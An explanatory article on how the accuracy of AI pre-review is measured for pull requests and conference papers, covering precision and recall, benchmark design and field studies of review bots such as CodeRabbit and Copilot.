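# The accuracy of AI pre-review for code and scientific papers

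## What AI pre-review is and how its accuracy is measured

In AI pre-review, a language model checks a code change or scientific paper before or alongside a human reviewer. Software companies and open-source projects use it on proposed code changes, and several large computer-science conferences have tried it on submitted papers. The model usually produces a list of comments, each describing a fault in the work. Its accuracy depends on both the share of real faults it reports and the share of its reported faults that are real. Measuring either share requires an independent way of knowing which faults are real, but no complete list of faults exists for most code and papers.

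### Code review and conference review

In software, reviewers look at a pull request, which is a proposed code change that its author submits for review before it is added to the project's main version. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The author opens the pull request, and either the author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, normally other developers. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on them, and the author replies and revises. Eventually someone accepts ("merges") the change, rejects it or closes the pull request. In an open-source project, a maintainer has that authority.

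Besides finding defects, code review spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and many comments ask for clearer names or a tidier structure. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates functional comments, which ask for a change in what the software does, from evolutionary ones, which ask for code that is easier to maintain. A tool can be good at one kind of comment and poor at the other.

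Machine learning papers mostly appear at annual conferences. About three reviewers, themselves researchers, read each paper in full and score it, and an area chair weighs their reviews. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes that a proper review takes two hours. The program chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest conferences in the field, say that reviewers judge a paper on its correctness and its significance. Their explanation of the 2027 submission rules describes correctness as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance as entirely subjective.

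Both arrangements depend on having enough reviewers, and authors now produce work faster than reviewers can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The rise in review volume is probably common, though, since most respondents to the survey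 in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported having more pull requests to review.

ICLR counted 11,603 paper submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, a 68% increase, while its reviewer pool grew by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that 40,559 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 already had at least three reviews in mid-November 2026.

AI pre-review does not necessarily make the volume of reviews easier to handle. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, and those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is a correlation, and teams with the worst backlogs may also be the first to turn to AI review. Developers did rate it as helpful to return more of the work to authors, for instance by having them go through an AI review before they submit anything to a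 colleague.

### How an AI reviewer works

A typical AI reviewer starts from the same material as a human reviewer. For a pull request, this is the title, the description and the diff, which lists the lines the author added and removed. For a paper, it is the manuscript, sometimes with supplementary files and code.

The next step is to fetch context. A tool that reviews code needs access to related files or the whole project, because a change can cause a bug in a file that the diff doesn't touch. For example, if a function now returns a different kind of value, code that calls it from another file may break. With papers, the missing context is often in the cited literature. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a reviewer called Skepthical that retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the manuscript's claims about them.

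The model then drafts comments. Zeng and colleagues define a complete code review comment as one that locates the problem, describes it and proposes a solution. Comments on papers can include more evidence. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an AI reviewer's comment on a method for simulating molecules. The reviewer claimed that a central matrix calculation could fail when the simulation's reference states became too similar. It quoted the sentence in the paper that introduced the calculation, the line of submitted code that passed the matrix to a standard library routine without any safeguard, and a warning from that library's documentation.

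Draft reviews contain mistakes, so many systems filter them. The simplest method is self-criticism, in which the model rereads its own comments and drops the ones it can't support. Zeng and colleagues instead collected several draft reviews of the same pull request and had a model merge them, keeping only the valid points. Skepthical checks equations with computer algebra and numbers with Python code. This is useful because a model that misread an equation once may misread it again when it checks its own comment. But a model still has to translate the paper's claim into something a program can test, and it can get that wrong too.

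Finally, the system posts the remaining comments. On a pull request, they appear beside the relevant lines under a bot account's name. For a paper, they usually form a single document, which may go to the authors, the reviewers or the chairs. Designers also limit how much the system posts. Kim and colleagues allowed their AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews of the same papers averaged 8.8.

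### Commenting and deciding

Most AI pre-review comments on the work itself. In September 2026, for example, ICLR (2026) offered authors a week's access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool before they submitted. Only the authors could see the feedback, not reviewers or chairs. A false alarm in this setting wastes some of an author's time and may lead to an unnecessary edit.

An AI can also comment on a human's review, which ICLR tried in 2025. The AI then flags vague or mistaken remarks by the reviewer, which it could do well without being able to find an error in the paper.

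When AI pre-review is used to accept or reject work, a false alarm can get sound work rejected. Arbuzov and colleagues propose an AI gate that would turn back a fifth of submissions before any human read them, though they make it optional and chose the one-fifth figure as a design setting. Some software companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the company StrongDM to its AI agents that humans must not review code. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran an automated check for references to nonexistent papers, which often flagged genuine ones, such as a foreign-language paper whose title the authors had translated. According to ICLR (2026), at least three people looked at each flagged submission, and the chairs rejected only those with confirmed fabrications.

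### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a pull request contains 10 faults and an AI reviewer posts 12 comments on it. Six comments each identify a different fault, and the other six report faults that don't exist.

Suppose a submission has 10 real faults and an AI reviewer makes 12 comments, 6 of which each correctly identify a different fault. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. Precision is the share of comments that are correct, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. The six wrong comments are false alarms. If two of the correct comments described the same fault, precision would stay at 50% but recall would drop to 50%, because the reviewer would have found only five faults.

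Now suppose the system attaches a confidence score to each comment and posts only those above some threshold. With invented but plausible numbers, raising the threshold might do this:

| Threshold | Comments posted | Correct | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 70% |

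The high threshold removes every false alarm but also half of the faults the system had found. No threshold recovers the four faults that the model never drafted a comment about. A developer who already ignores most bot comments might still prefer the bottom row, while a team working on security-critical code might accept the top one.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The three rows score 0.55, 0.50 and 0.46. The low threshold scores highest here, but only because F1 weights precision and recall equally, and the people reading the comments may value one more than the other.

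False-alarm rates can be calculated per comment, per paper or per correct program, and these measures can move in opposite directions. Zubeldia and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, first with a one-sentence prompt and then with long instructions. The longer prompt cut clearly false comments from 12 to 9 and total comments from 131 to 69. The false-alarm rate therefore fell per paper but rose per comment, from about 9% to 13%.

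### Deciding which comments are correct

The worked example took the 10 faults as given. Real studies have to establish what the faults are, or at least judge each comment, and they use four standards to do so.

One way to measure accuracy is to insert known errors into a real paper or program, run the AI reviewer and see whether it reports them. Zubeldia and colleagues had a language model make the edits, which ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. This method measures recall directly, because the researchers know which errors they inserted. But the result depends on which errors they chose, and Zubeldia and colleagues warn that theirs may not match those that occur naturally. Planted errors tend to be local and clear-cut, whereas a flaw such as a missing control experiment is hard to plant and hard to score. False alarms are also hard to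 count, because the original paper may contain real errors, and an AI reviewer that finds one deserves credit.

Past human reviews are a source of naturally occurring faults. Benchmarks such as SWR-Bench take old pull requests, extract the problems that reviewers raised at the time, and check how many of them the AI reviewer also raises. But human reviewers overlook things, and when an AI reports a real bug that nobody mentioned, these benchmarks count the report as a false alarm. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers, roughly a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar human counterpart, which gives an idea of how often this could happen. The study also found that one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had raised about the same paper. A competent second expert, scored against the first, would therefore seem to miss about three-quarters of the faults, so low recall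 on this measure is weak evidence of a poor reviewer.

Expert adjudication avoids the problem by asking specialists to judge each comment directly. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms by humans and AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones, and then judged whether those of at least marginal significance had sufficient evidence. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, and few research groups could spend that long on every new model. Experts also disagree. Arbuzov and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Experts should disagree less about whether an equation has the wrong sign than about whether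 to accept a paper, but many review comments fall between the two. A more important limit for pre-review is that adjudication measures precision but not recall, because experts rate only the comments they are given and don't count the faults that nobody raised.

Some studies replace the experts with language models. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies to decide whether each review had caught the planted errors, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. Using models is cheap and consistent, but they can agree on a wrong answer, and humans checked the models' decisions for only one paper.

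The easiest things to measure are what users do and say. On pull requests, researchers compute the acceptance rate of comments, the share that developers acted on or marked as resolved. At conferences, organisers send authors a questionnaire. In a pilot of Google's tool at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% of participants called the feedback helpful, as ICLR reported when it adopted the tool. Neither method measures accuracy directly, because a comment that misreads a proof can still prompt the author to rewrite a confusing paragraph, and an author may ignore a correct comment when a deadline is close. More specific questions get closer to measuring accuracy. At ICML, another large machine-learning conference, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said that the tool had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. This figure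 still excludes authors who didn't respond, and it doesn't count the gaps that the tool missed.

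## Review bots on open-source pull requests

Open-source projects are the easiest place to see how developers treat AI review comments, because anyone can read their pull requests. On GitHub, each comment on a changed line opens a thread. A developer can reply, change the code, mark the thread as resolved or do nothing. Three large studies from 2026 each counted a different response as success, and the success rates they reported for review bots range from 17% to 71%.

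### Replies to CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit, a commercial review bot, had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub by March 2026. Before it comments, it maps how the parts of a project depend on one another, runs more than 25 conventional code-checking tools, and looks up past issues and the team's earlier feedback. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) examined 239 projects that had used CodeRabbit regularly. It collected the 332,693 comments that the bot had opened threads with between September 2023 and September 2025, and kept only the 31,073 that a developer had answered.

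The researchers labelled 297 of the replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the answered comments, meaning they changed the code or said they would. They referred another 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The rejection figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers instructed GPT-5.1 to record a rejection unless the reply agreed with the comment or called in another person, so a developer who only asked the bot a question would count as rejecting its comment.

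Developers also rejected comments for reasons other than being wrong:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Share of all answered comments |
|---|---|---|
| The fault did not exist | 43% | 24% |
| The developer had chosen a weaker solution on purpose | 24% | 13% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18% | 10% |
| The point was outside the purpose of the pull request | 10% | 6% |
| Someone had already dealt with the point | 5% | 3% |

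Less than half of the rejected comments are false alarms in the strict sense, where the reported fault doesn't exist. For example, CodeRabbit warned that a program could keep requesting new pages of questions forever, and the developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page. In another case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a new function, and the developer didn't dispute the point but didn't want error handling in a prototype.

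Lin and colleagues attributed 43.4% of the false alarms to CodeRabbit misreading the code it was reviewing, and another 43.0% to it misunderstanding how the whole system was meant to behave. Only 10.3% came from code in another file that it hadn't taken into account, so giving such a bot more files would probably not remove most of its false alarms.

About three-quarters of the answered comments were functional, and the rest concerned maintainability. Developers rejected both kinds about equally often (56.2% and 56.7%), but for different reasons. They dismissed 35.1% of the functional comments and 25.1% of the maintainability comments as invalid, a category that includes redundant and out-of-scope comments. They more often accepted that a maintainability suggestion was technically sound but rejected it anyway, probably because suggestions such as splitting a function in two are more a matter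 of taste than claims that a program will crash.

Over the two years, the share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, or 12.5 points in total, and the share they rejected fell by about as much. Among the rejected comments, invalid ones became less common relative to valid but unwanted ones, though the decline in outright false alarms was not statistically significant on its own. Better models are a likely cause, but the mix of projects and of developers who replied may also have changed. The data end in September 2025, so they provide little evidence about bots running on late-2026 models.

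### Resolved threads from Copilot, Cursor and Codex

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) counted resolved threads instead of replies. It covered 54,713 comments by three AI agents (GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor) in 341 Python projects. Each project had at least 1,000 pull requests and at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

Project members resolved 72.9% of Copilot's 45,668 comments, 67.2% of Cursor's 6,778 and 54.8% of Codex's 2,267. Copilot's comments made up about 85% of all resolved comments, although the abstract gives that share as 72.9%.

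The agents comment on different things, so these rates don't rank them by accuracy. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write something. Developers can correct a line of documentation in seconds but need to investigate a suspected bug. Across all the agents, developers acted on about 74% of maintainability comments and 67% of functional ones.

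To make the measure reflect human judgement, Cynthia and colleagues dropped threads that only an AI agent had resolved and counted an unresolved comment as useful if a developer had written that the problem was fixed. The rest of their analysis used the remaining 53,086 comments, of which 37,512 (71%) counted as useful.

The paper is unclear about when developers created the pull requests it covers. It states that the researchers collected the data in early 2026 but analysed only pull requests created up to December 2023. It also states that each project needed at least one pull request from after December 2024. The 2023 date can hardly be right. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025), the feature became generally available in April 2025, after a public preview of just over a month. An old pull request can still receive a new comment, but Copilot is very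 unlikely to have left more than 45,000 comments on pull requests that were already over a year old. Most of the comments probably date from 2025, around the same time as the later CodeRabbit data.

#### Why threads stay unresolved

Developers had left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of those had any reply. The researchers read 470 of the threads in which the pull request's author had replied. Most often, in 114 threads, the author accepted the point or fixed the problem but never marked the thread as resolved. In 112 threads the author defended the code as a deliberate design decision, and in 67 the author said that the comment was wrong. Other authors questioned the comment, postponed the work, or handed it to a colleague or back to an AI agent.

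Experienced contributors wrote 81 of the 112 defences of a design decision, but complaints about wrong comments came about equally from experienced and occasional contributors. Defending a design takes knowledge of the project's history, which occasional contributors and a bot reading the current code may both lack.

#### What predicts resolution

The best predictor was whether the comment included replacement code that the developer could apply directly. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments with such code and 64.6% of those without it. After adjustment for the comment's length, clarity and other features, replacement code multiplied the odds of a useful outcome by 1.62. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar pattern in more than 22,000 comments from 16 review tools of an older generation. Short comments and those with code snippets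 led to changes more often.

Cynthia and colleagues could predict very little about a comment's usefulness from the comment itself. Their full statistical model had an AUC of 0.58, meaning that it would rate a useful comment above an unused one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model also included no measure of whether a comment was correct. Replacement code is easier to apply than a suggestion in words, but it can be just as wrong.

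### Why 36% and 71% do not conflict

The CodeRabbit figure covers only comments that drew a reply, about 9% of the total. Developers have more reason to reply when they disagree, because they may want to leave an explanation for colleagues. If they agree, they can just fix the code and click "resolve". The 71% figure covers nearly all comments, including those that developers handled without replying.

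In an invented example, a bot posts 100 comments. Developers fix the problems raised in 65 without replying and mark those threads as resolved, ignore 25, and reply to 10. Their replies accept 4 comments and reject 6, and they resolve the 4 accepted threads and 2 of the rejected ones. The bot's acceptance rate is 40% by Lin and colleagues' method and 71% by counting resolved threads, so one bot on one set of pull requests could produce both results. The real studies also differed in the bots, projects and programming languages they covered.

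Resolving a thread also doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. The author of a pull request can resolve any thread on it, as can anyone with write access to the project, according to GitHub's *Update conversation resolution permissions* (2018). Projects can also block a merge until every thread is resolved. When GitHub introduced that option, developers were leaving half of all review threads unresolved at merging, according to its *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations (beta)* (2021). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now recommends the setting in *Default Branch Should Require All Conversations To Be Resolved Before Merge*, because people may otherwise forget or ignore important comments. Where a project uses it, a developer who thinks the bot is wrong must still resolve the thread before the work can be merged. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that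 resolution is an imperfect sign of usefulness, and they don't separate projects with this setting from the rest.

A stricter measure gives a much lower number. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) looked only at comments with replacement code and counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged version was closer to that code than to the original. Across 300 projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

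| Bots | What counted as success | Counted out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | A reply that accepts the comment | 31,073 comments with a reply | 36% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex | A person resolved the thread or reported a fix | 53,086 comments | 71% |
| 16 review bots, including CodeRabbit, Copilot and Cursor | The suggested code appears in the merged version | 88,011 code suggestions | 17% |

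Adoption is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of these cases, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment had identified a real problem. In 11.2%, the developer claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers found no matching change, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on developers' replies. Comparing bots with human reviewers is also not quite fair to the bots, because a developer often needs a human reviewer's approval to merge but can usually ignore a bot without consequences.

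### Acceptance is not accuracy

None of these rates can be converted into a false-alarm rate for all of a bot's comments. In 7,570 replies, developers told CodeRabbit that the fault it reported didn't exist. Those replies make up 24% of the answered comments but 2.3% of all 332,693. Nobody knows how many of the 301,620 unanswered comments were correct, so even if every reply was right, the false-alarm rate per comment could be anywhere between 2.3% and 93%. The Copilot study gives some developers' reasons for leaving threads unresolved, but it also doesn't show whether those who gave no reason had found a mistake in the comment or had run out of time.

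Developers' verdicts can also be wrong. A developer may apply a pointless change because it is quicker than arguing, or dismiss a real bug that appears only under rare conditions.

This kind of data doesn't record missed bugs, because a thread exists only where the bot commented. For example, two bots might review a pull request that contains ten bugs. One reports one bug, the other reports eight, and the developer fixes every bug they report. Both bots have an acceptance rate of 100%, but the first missed 90% of the bugs and the second missed 20%. Only a test on known bugs would show this difference.

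Precision is easier to measure in the field, by having experts check a random sample of all a bot's comments, answered or not. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this for human reviewers. Experts classed 764 comments from ten popular Python projects as technically correct and 65 as incorrect, an error rate of about 8%. Vague comments and those that nobody could judge from the available material had already been removed, so the error rate for all reviewer comments may differ. The studies of CodeRabbit, Copilot and the other agents include no such check on a random sample of bot comments, so there is no comparable figure for bots.

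### Merge rates and "signal"

Another approach is to look at what happens to the whole pull request. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, Mining Software Repositories conference, 2026) responds to industry reports that most pull requests need no human comments once AI review is switched on. It compares pull requests on which only bots commented with those on which only people did. The pull requests came from a public dataset of work by AI coding agents, so the bots were reviewing AI-written code.

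Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 bot-only pull requests and 68.4% of the 1,176 human-only ones. They closed 34.9% of the bot-only group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the human-only group, and the rest were still open. Where both bots and people had commented, the merge rate was between 61% and 68%.

Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to explain the difference by the quality of the bots' comments. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes, security holes, poor performance or bad architecture, and as noise otherwise. In 59 (60.2%) of the 98 bot-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments were signal. Twelve of the 13 bots involved averaged less than 60% signal. They conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to the abandonment of pull requests.

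The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the researchers didn't score the comments on the 127 bot-only pull requests that projects merged. If those comments were just as noisy, noise can't explain why the others failed. A lack of interest from maintainers could be a simpler explanation for the low merge rate, whatever the bot wrote. Maintainers choose which pull requests to spend time on, and one that interests nobody will have only a bot's comments when someone eventually closes it.

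The signal share doesn't measure precision either, because a false warning about a crash counts as signal, while a correct remark that a report adds up the wrong column may count as noise. The researchers hand-checked the comments that matched their keywords, but this doesn't recover correct comments that contain no keyword. Also, 36 of the 98 closed pull requests involved a GitHub bot that mainly posts alerts from automated security scans, so the results don't describe language-model reviewers alone.

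### Withholding comments that developers would reject

Lin and colleagues propose reducing the burden on developers with a small model that would read each CodeRabbit comment together with the code change and withhold the comment if it predicted that the developer would reject it. They trained several models on the 30,776 comments that GPT-5.1 had labelled and tested them on the 297 that people had labelled. The best was a version of Qwen3-4B, which is small enough that running it on every comment takes little compute. It caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected, which gives an F1 score of 76%. GPT-5.1 without special training scored at most 24%, because it hardly ever predicted a rejection.

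A filter that withheld every comment would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of comments that were rejected. If that share were 56.3%, as in the full dataset, the filter's F1 score would be 72%, so a score of 76% is only slightly better.

At the reported precision and recall, the filter would withhold more than half of the comments that developers would accept or discuss. Of 1,000 answered comments, developers would reject 563 and accept or discuss 437. The filter would withhold about 490 of the rejected comments and about 230 of the others, or about 720 in total. If rejections made up only half of the test sample, a smaller share than in the full dataset, the filter would still withhold about 40% of the comments that developers would accept or discuss.

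Some of the 490 "correctly" withheld comments would also be sound, since 42% of the rejections in the study concerned valid suggestions that the developer didn't want. If many developers declined requests for error handling in prototypes, a filter trained on their replies could withhold the same request in a payment system. It would also learn from any replies that wrongly dismissed real bugs. The F1 score counts these mistakes equally, whether the lost comment was about a variable name or a security hole. The training data contain only answered comments, so it is unknown how the filter would treat the kind that developers usually fix without replying.

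A filter could instead predict whether a comment is true, but current models are poor at this. Pan and colleagues gave several models access to the project's code and asked them to judge 359 review comments, 130 of which were wrong. The general-purpose models caught between 2% and 21% of the wrong comments; GPT-5.5 caught 9% and Claude Opus 5 caught 12%. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task caught 38% while passing almost 99% of the correct comments. Its performance on comments from real bots is uncertain, because the researchers made most of the wrong comments by altering correct human ones, for example by reversing a statement or attaching the comment to the wrong lines.

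## Code reviewers tested against known bugs

Researchers measure how many bugs an AI reviewer misses by comparing its comments with a list of known bugs, and they count any comment that matches none of them as a false alarm. The list may come from past reviews, bugs that researchers insert, or later bug fixes, and the results depend heavily on which source they use.

### SWR-Bench

Zeng and colleagues built SWR-Bench, first released in September 2025, from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They discarded pull requests that had more than 10 commits (recorded changes) or no review comments, which left 21,350. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the discussion of each one and listed the problems that had led the author to change something. It did this three times, and the researchers kept a pull request only if all three lists agreed. They also removed any whose reviewers had missed a bug that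 a later commit fixed. Pairs of graduate students checked 2,000 of the remaining pull requests and dropped any whose only problems were formatting or documentation.

The benchmark has 500 pull requests with known problems, averaging 1.9 each, and 500 clean ones with none. Pull requests in the two groups are similar in size, so a model can't tell them apart by length. The AI reviewer gets each pull request as it stood before the first human review, along with the whole project. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, splits the review into separate comments and matches them to the known problems they identify. Its matches agreed with human experts' judgments about 90% of the time.

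The researchers compared several ways of prompting a model. Some of the results were:

| Method and model | Comments per pull request | False alarms per pull request | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, GPT-5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 15% | 36% |
| Detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 1.1 | 17% | 23% |
| Short prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 2.3 | 8% | 21% |
| Prompt with warnings from conventional code checkers, DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 3% | 28% |

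The newest model in the test was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, though how they came about is still instructive.

Much of the low precision comes from the clean half of the pull requests, where every comment counts as a false alarm. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the detailed prompt, the published figures imply a precision of about 33% on the pull requests with known problems, twice the overall rate. They also imply that it posted about 1.3 comments per pull request in both halves, so the number of comments was little guide to whether the code needed changes.

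Recall fell from 38% on pull requests with one known problem to 9% on those with five or more. The reviewer averaged only about one and a half comments on the latter group, so it could not have reported most of the problems even if every comment had been right. Zeng and colleagues take the drop as a sign that AI reviewers struggle with complex changes, but telling the reviewer to write more comments might have raised recall.

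Chance also affected which problems a model found. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each pull request ten times and merged the reviews, recall rose from 14% to 30%, while precision stayed at about 17%. The models did better on functional problems than on maintainability problems. GPT-5 found 65% of the functional problems, but only 15% of its comments about functional problems matched a known one.

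Some of those unmatched comments could have been real bugs that the human reviewers overlooked. Zeng and colleagues read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's functional false alarms and classified them by cause. Of these, 48 were based on a misreading of the surrounding code. One warned that an operation might fail on the wrong type of data, although the same commit guaranteed the right type. Another 17 treated a large change as a risk in itself, 16 were too vague to act on, and 13 failed to account for the project's conventions. None of the named categories covers real bugs, which suggests that bugs missing from the benchmark's list were not the main cause of the false alarms. However, the researchers were looking for reasons the comments were wrong, and experts who didn't know how the benchmark had scored them might have accepted a few.

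### Inserted bugs and real pull requests

Scores are much higher when researchers insert the bugs themselves. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 small code changes, each with one inserted bug such as a missing check or a password left in the code. It also tested the models on 50 real bug-fix pull requests from large projects, including React and Flask. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The other four scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on the first set and no more than 0.05 on the second.

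Kumar and colleagues call the size of the change the dominant predictor of success. Haiku's F1 score was 0.66 on changes of under 10 lines, 0.80 on those of 10 to 50 lines, 0.07 on those of 50 to 150 lines and 0.04 on longer ones. Kumar and colleagues recommend splitting large pull requests into pieces before giving them to the model. However, none of the changes with inserted bugs was longer than 40 lines, and 48 of the 50 real pull requests were longer than 50. The sharp drop at 50 lines could therefore be due to the size of the changes or to the difference between artificial and real code. Splitting may still help, but they didn't test it.

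#### How much of the drop comes from the list of faults

The list of faults for the real pull requests was poor. A program generated it by marking each section of code that a fix had removed or changed as the location of a bug. Developers often tidy other code while fixing a bug, so some of those sections probably had nothing wrong with them. The study's totals imply about 240 listed faults in the 50 pull requests, or nearly five each, while Haiku posted an average of two comments per pull request. Even if every comment had matched a different fault, Haiku's F1 score would have been only about 0.6.

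The bugs may already have been fixed in the new code the models reviewed, which would be a worse problem. Kumar and colleagues describe giving the models the pull request's changes, and they don't mention reversing the fixes first. If the fixes weren't reversed, a good reviewer had no reason to report the bugs.

The same study also ran Haiku on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and 136 reference comments that people selected. Haiku found 56 of the 136 faults and posted 116 comments that matched none of them, for a recall of 41%, a precision of 33% and an F1 score of 0.36. About 0.48 of the total drop in F1 from 0.85 to 0.07 therefore appears on real pull requests even with a human-made reference list, and the remaining 0.30 could come from the automatic list. This division is rough because the two sets of real pull requests came from different projects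 and had different judges.

The human-made list probably has gaps too. If half of Haiku's 116 unmatched comments described real faults missing from it, adding those faults would raise precision to 66%, recall to 59% and F1 to 0.62. This calculation favors Haiku because it adds faults that Haiku found but none that everyone overlooked. An F1 of 0.62 is still well below 0.85, so real pull requests are probably harder for AI reviewers, but not by nearly as much as the fall to 0.07 suggests.

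The Martian results are also more recent than SWR-Bench's, although they date from around March 2026. Haiku came ninth on the leaderboard, between GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted half as many comments and found only 30 of the 136 faults, with slightly higher precision (35%). Smaller differences in the study deserve less trust. For example, Kumar and colleagues report that pooling Haiku's comments with Sonnet's lowered recall from 29% to 23%. This shouldn't be possible, because adding comments can't reduce the number of faults found. One of the researchers also works for VibeOps, which makes a code-review product, and all the models used its prompt.

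*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on differences between two versions of a code change rather than on the comments reviewers happened to write. A model wrote its own version from the description, and the differences between that and the version the project had merged became a checklist of points that a good review of the model's version should raise. The benchmark covers 2,500 pull requests in five programming languages, including 250 bug-free ones where the right response is no comment. However, the merged version is only one way to make the change, so a difference from it isn't necessarily a fault.

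### Correct programs that models reject

Researchers can be much surer which programs are correct when the programs are short. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each solution met the task's description. Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a "false negative". Here it is called a false alarm, and its rate is the share of correct programs that a model rejects. A miss is a buggy program that the model accepts.

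The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, the shortest and longest prompts gave these results:

| Model | False alarms, yes or no only | False alarms, explain and fix | Misses, yes or no only | Misses, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
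| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% |

The longest prompt produced more false alarms than the shortest for every model on all three sets of tasks. Asking only for an explanation raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval to 59% but lowered Mistral's to 31%.

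The longer prompts mostly made the models stricter, so they missed fewer bugs but rejected many more correct programs. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

Of the models' explanations for rejecting correct programs, 48% claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. A few rejections may have been fair, since a solution can pass a task's tests without doing everything the description requires.

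Having the models give a verdict before explaining it may have contributed, because the explanation couldn't inform the verdict. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which models did better when they analysed the code before judging it than when they were given simple prompts. Longer instructions don't always produce more false alarms, as Zubeldia and colleagues found with machine-learning papers.

An AI reviewer can also correctly reject a program but misidentify the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanations described the symptom correctly in 98% of cases but the type of bug in only 59%. A developer who followed a mistaken explanation could waste time on the wrong part of the code.

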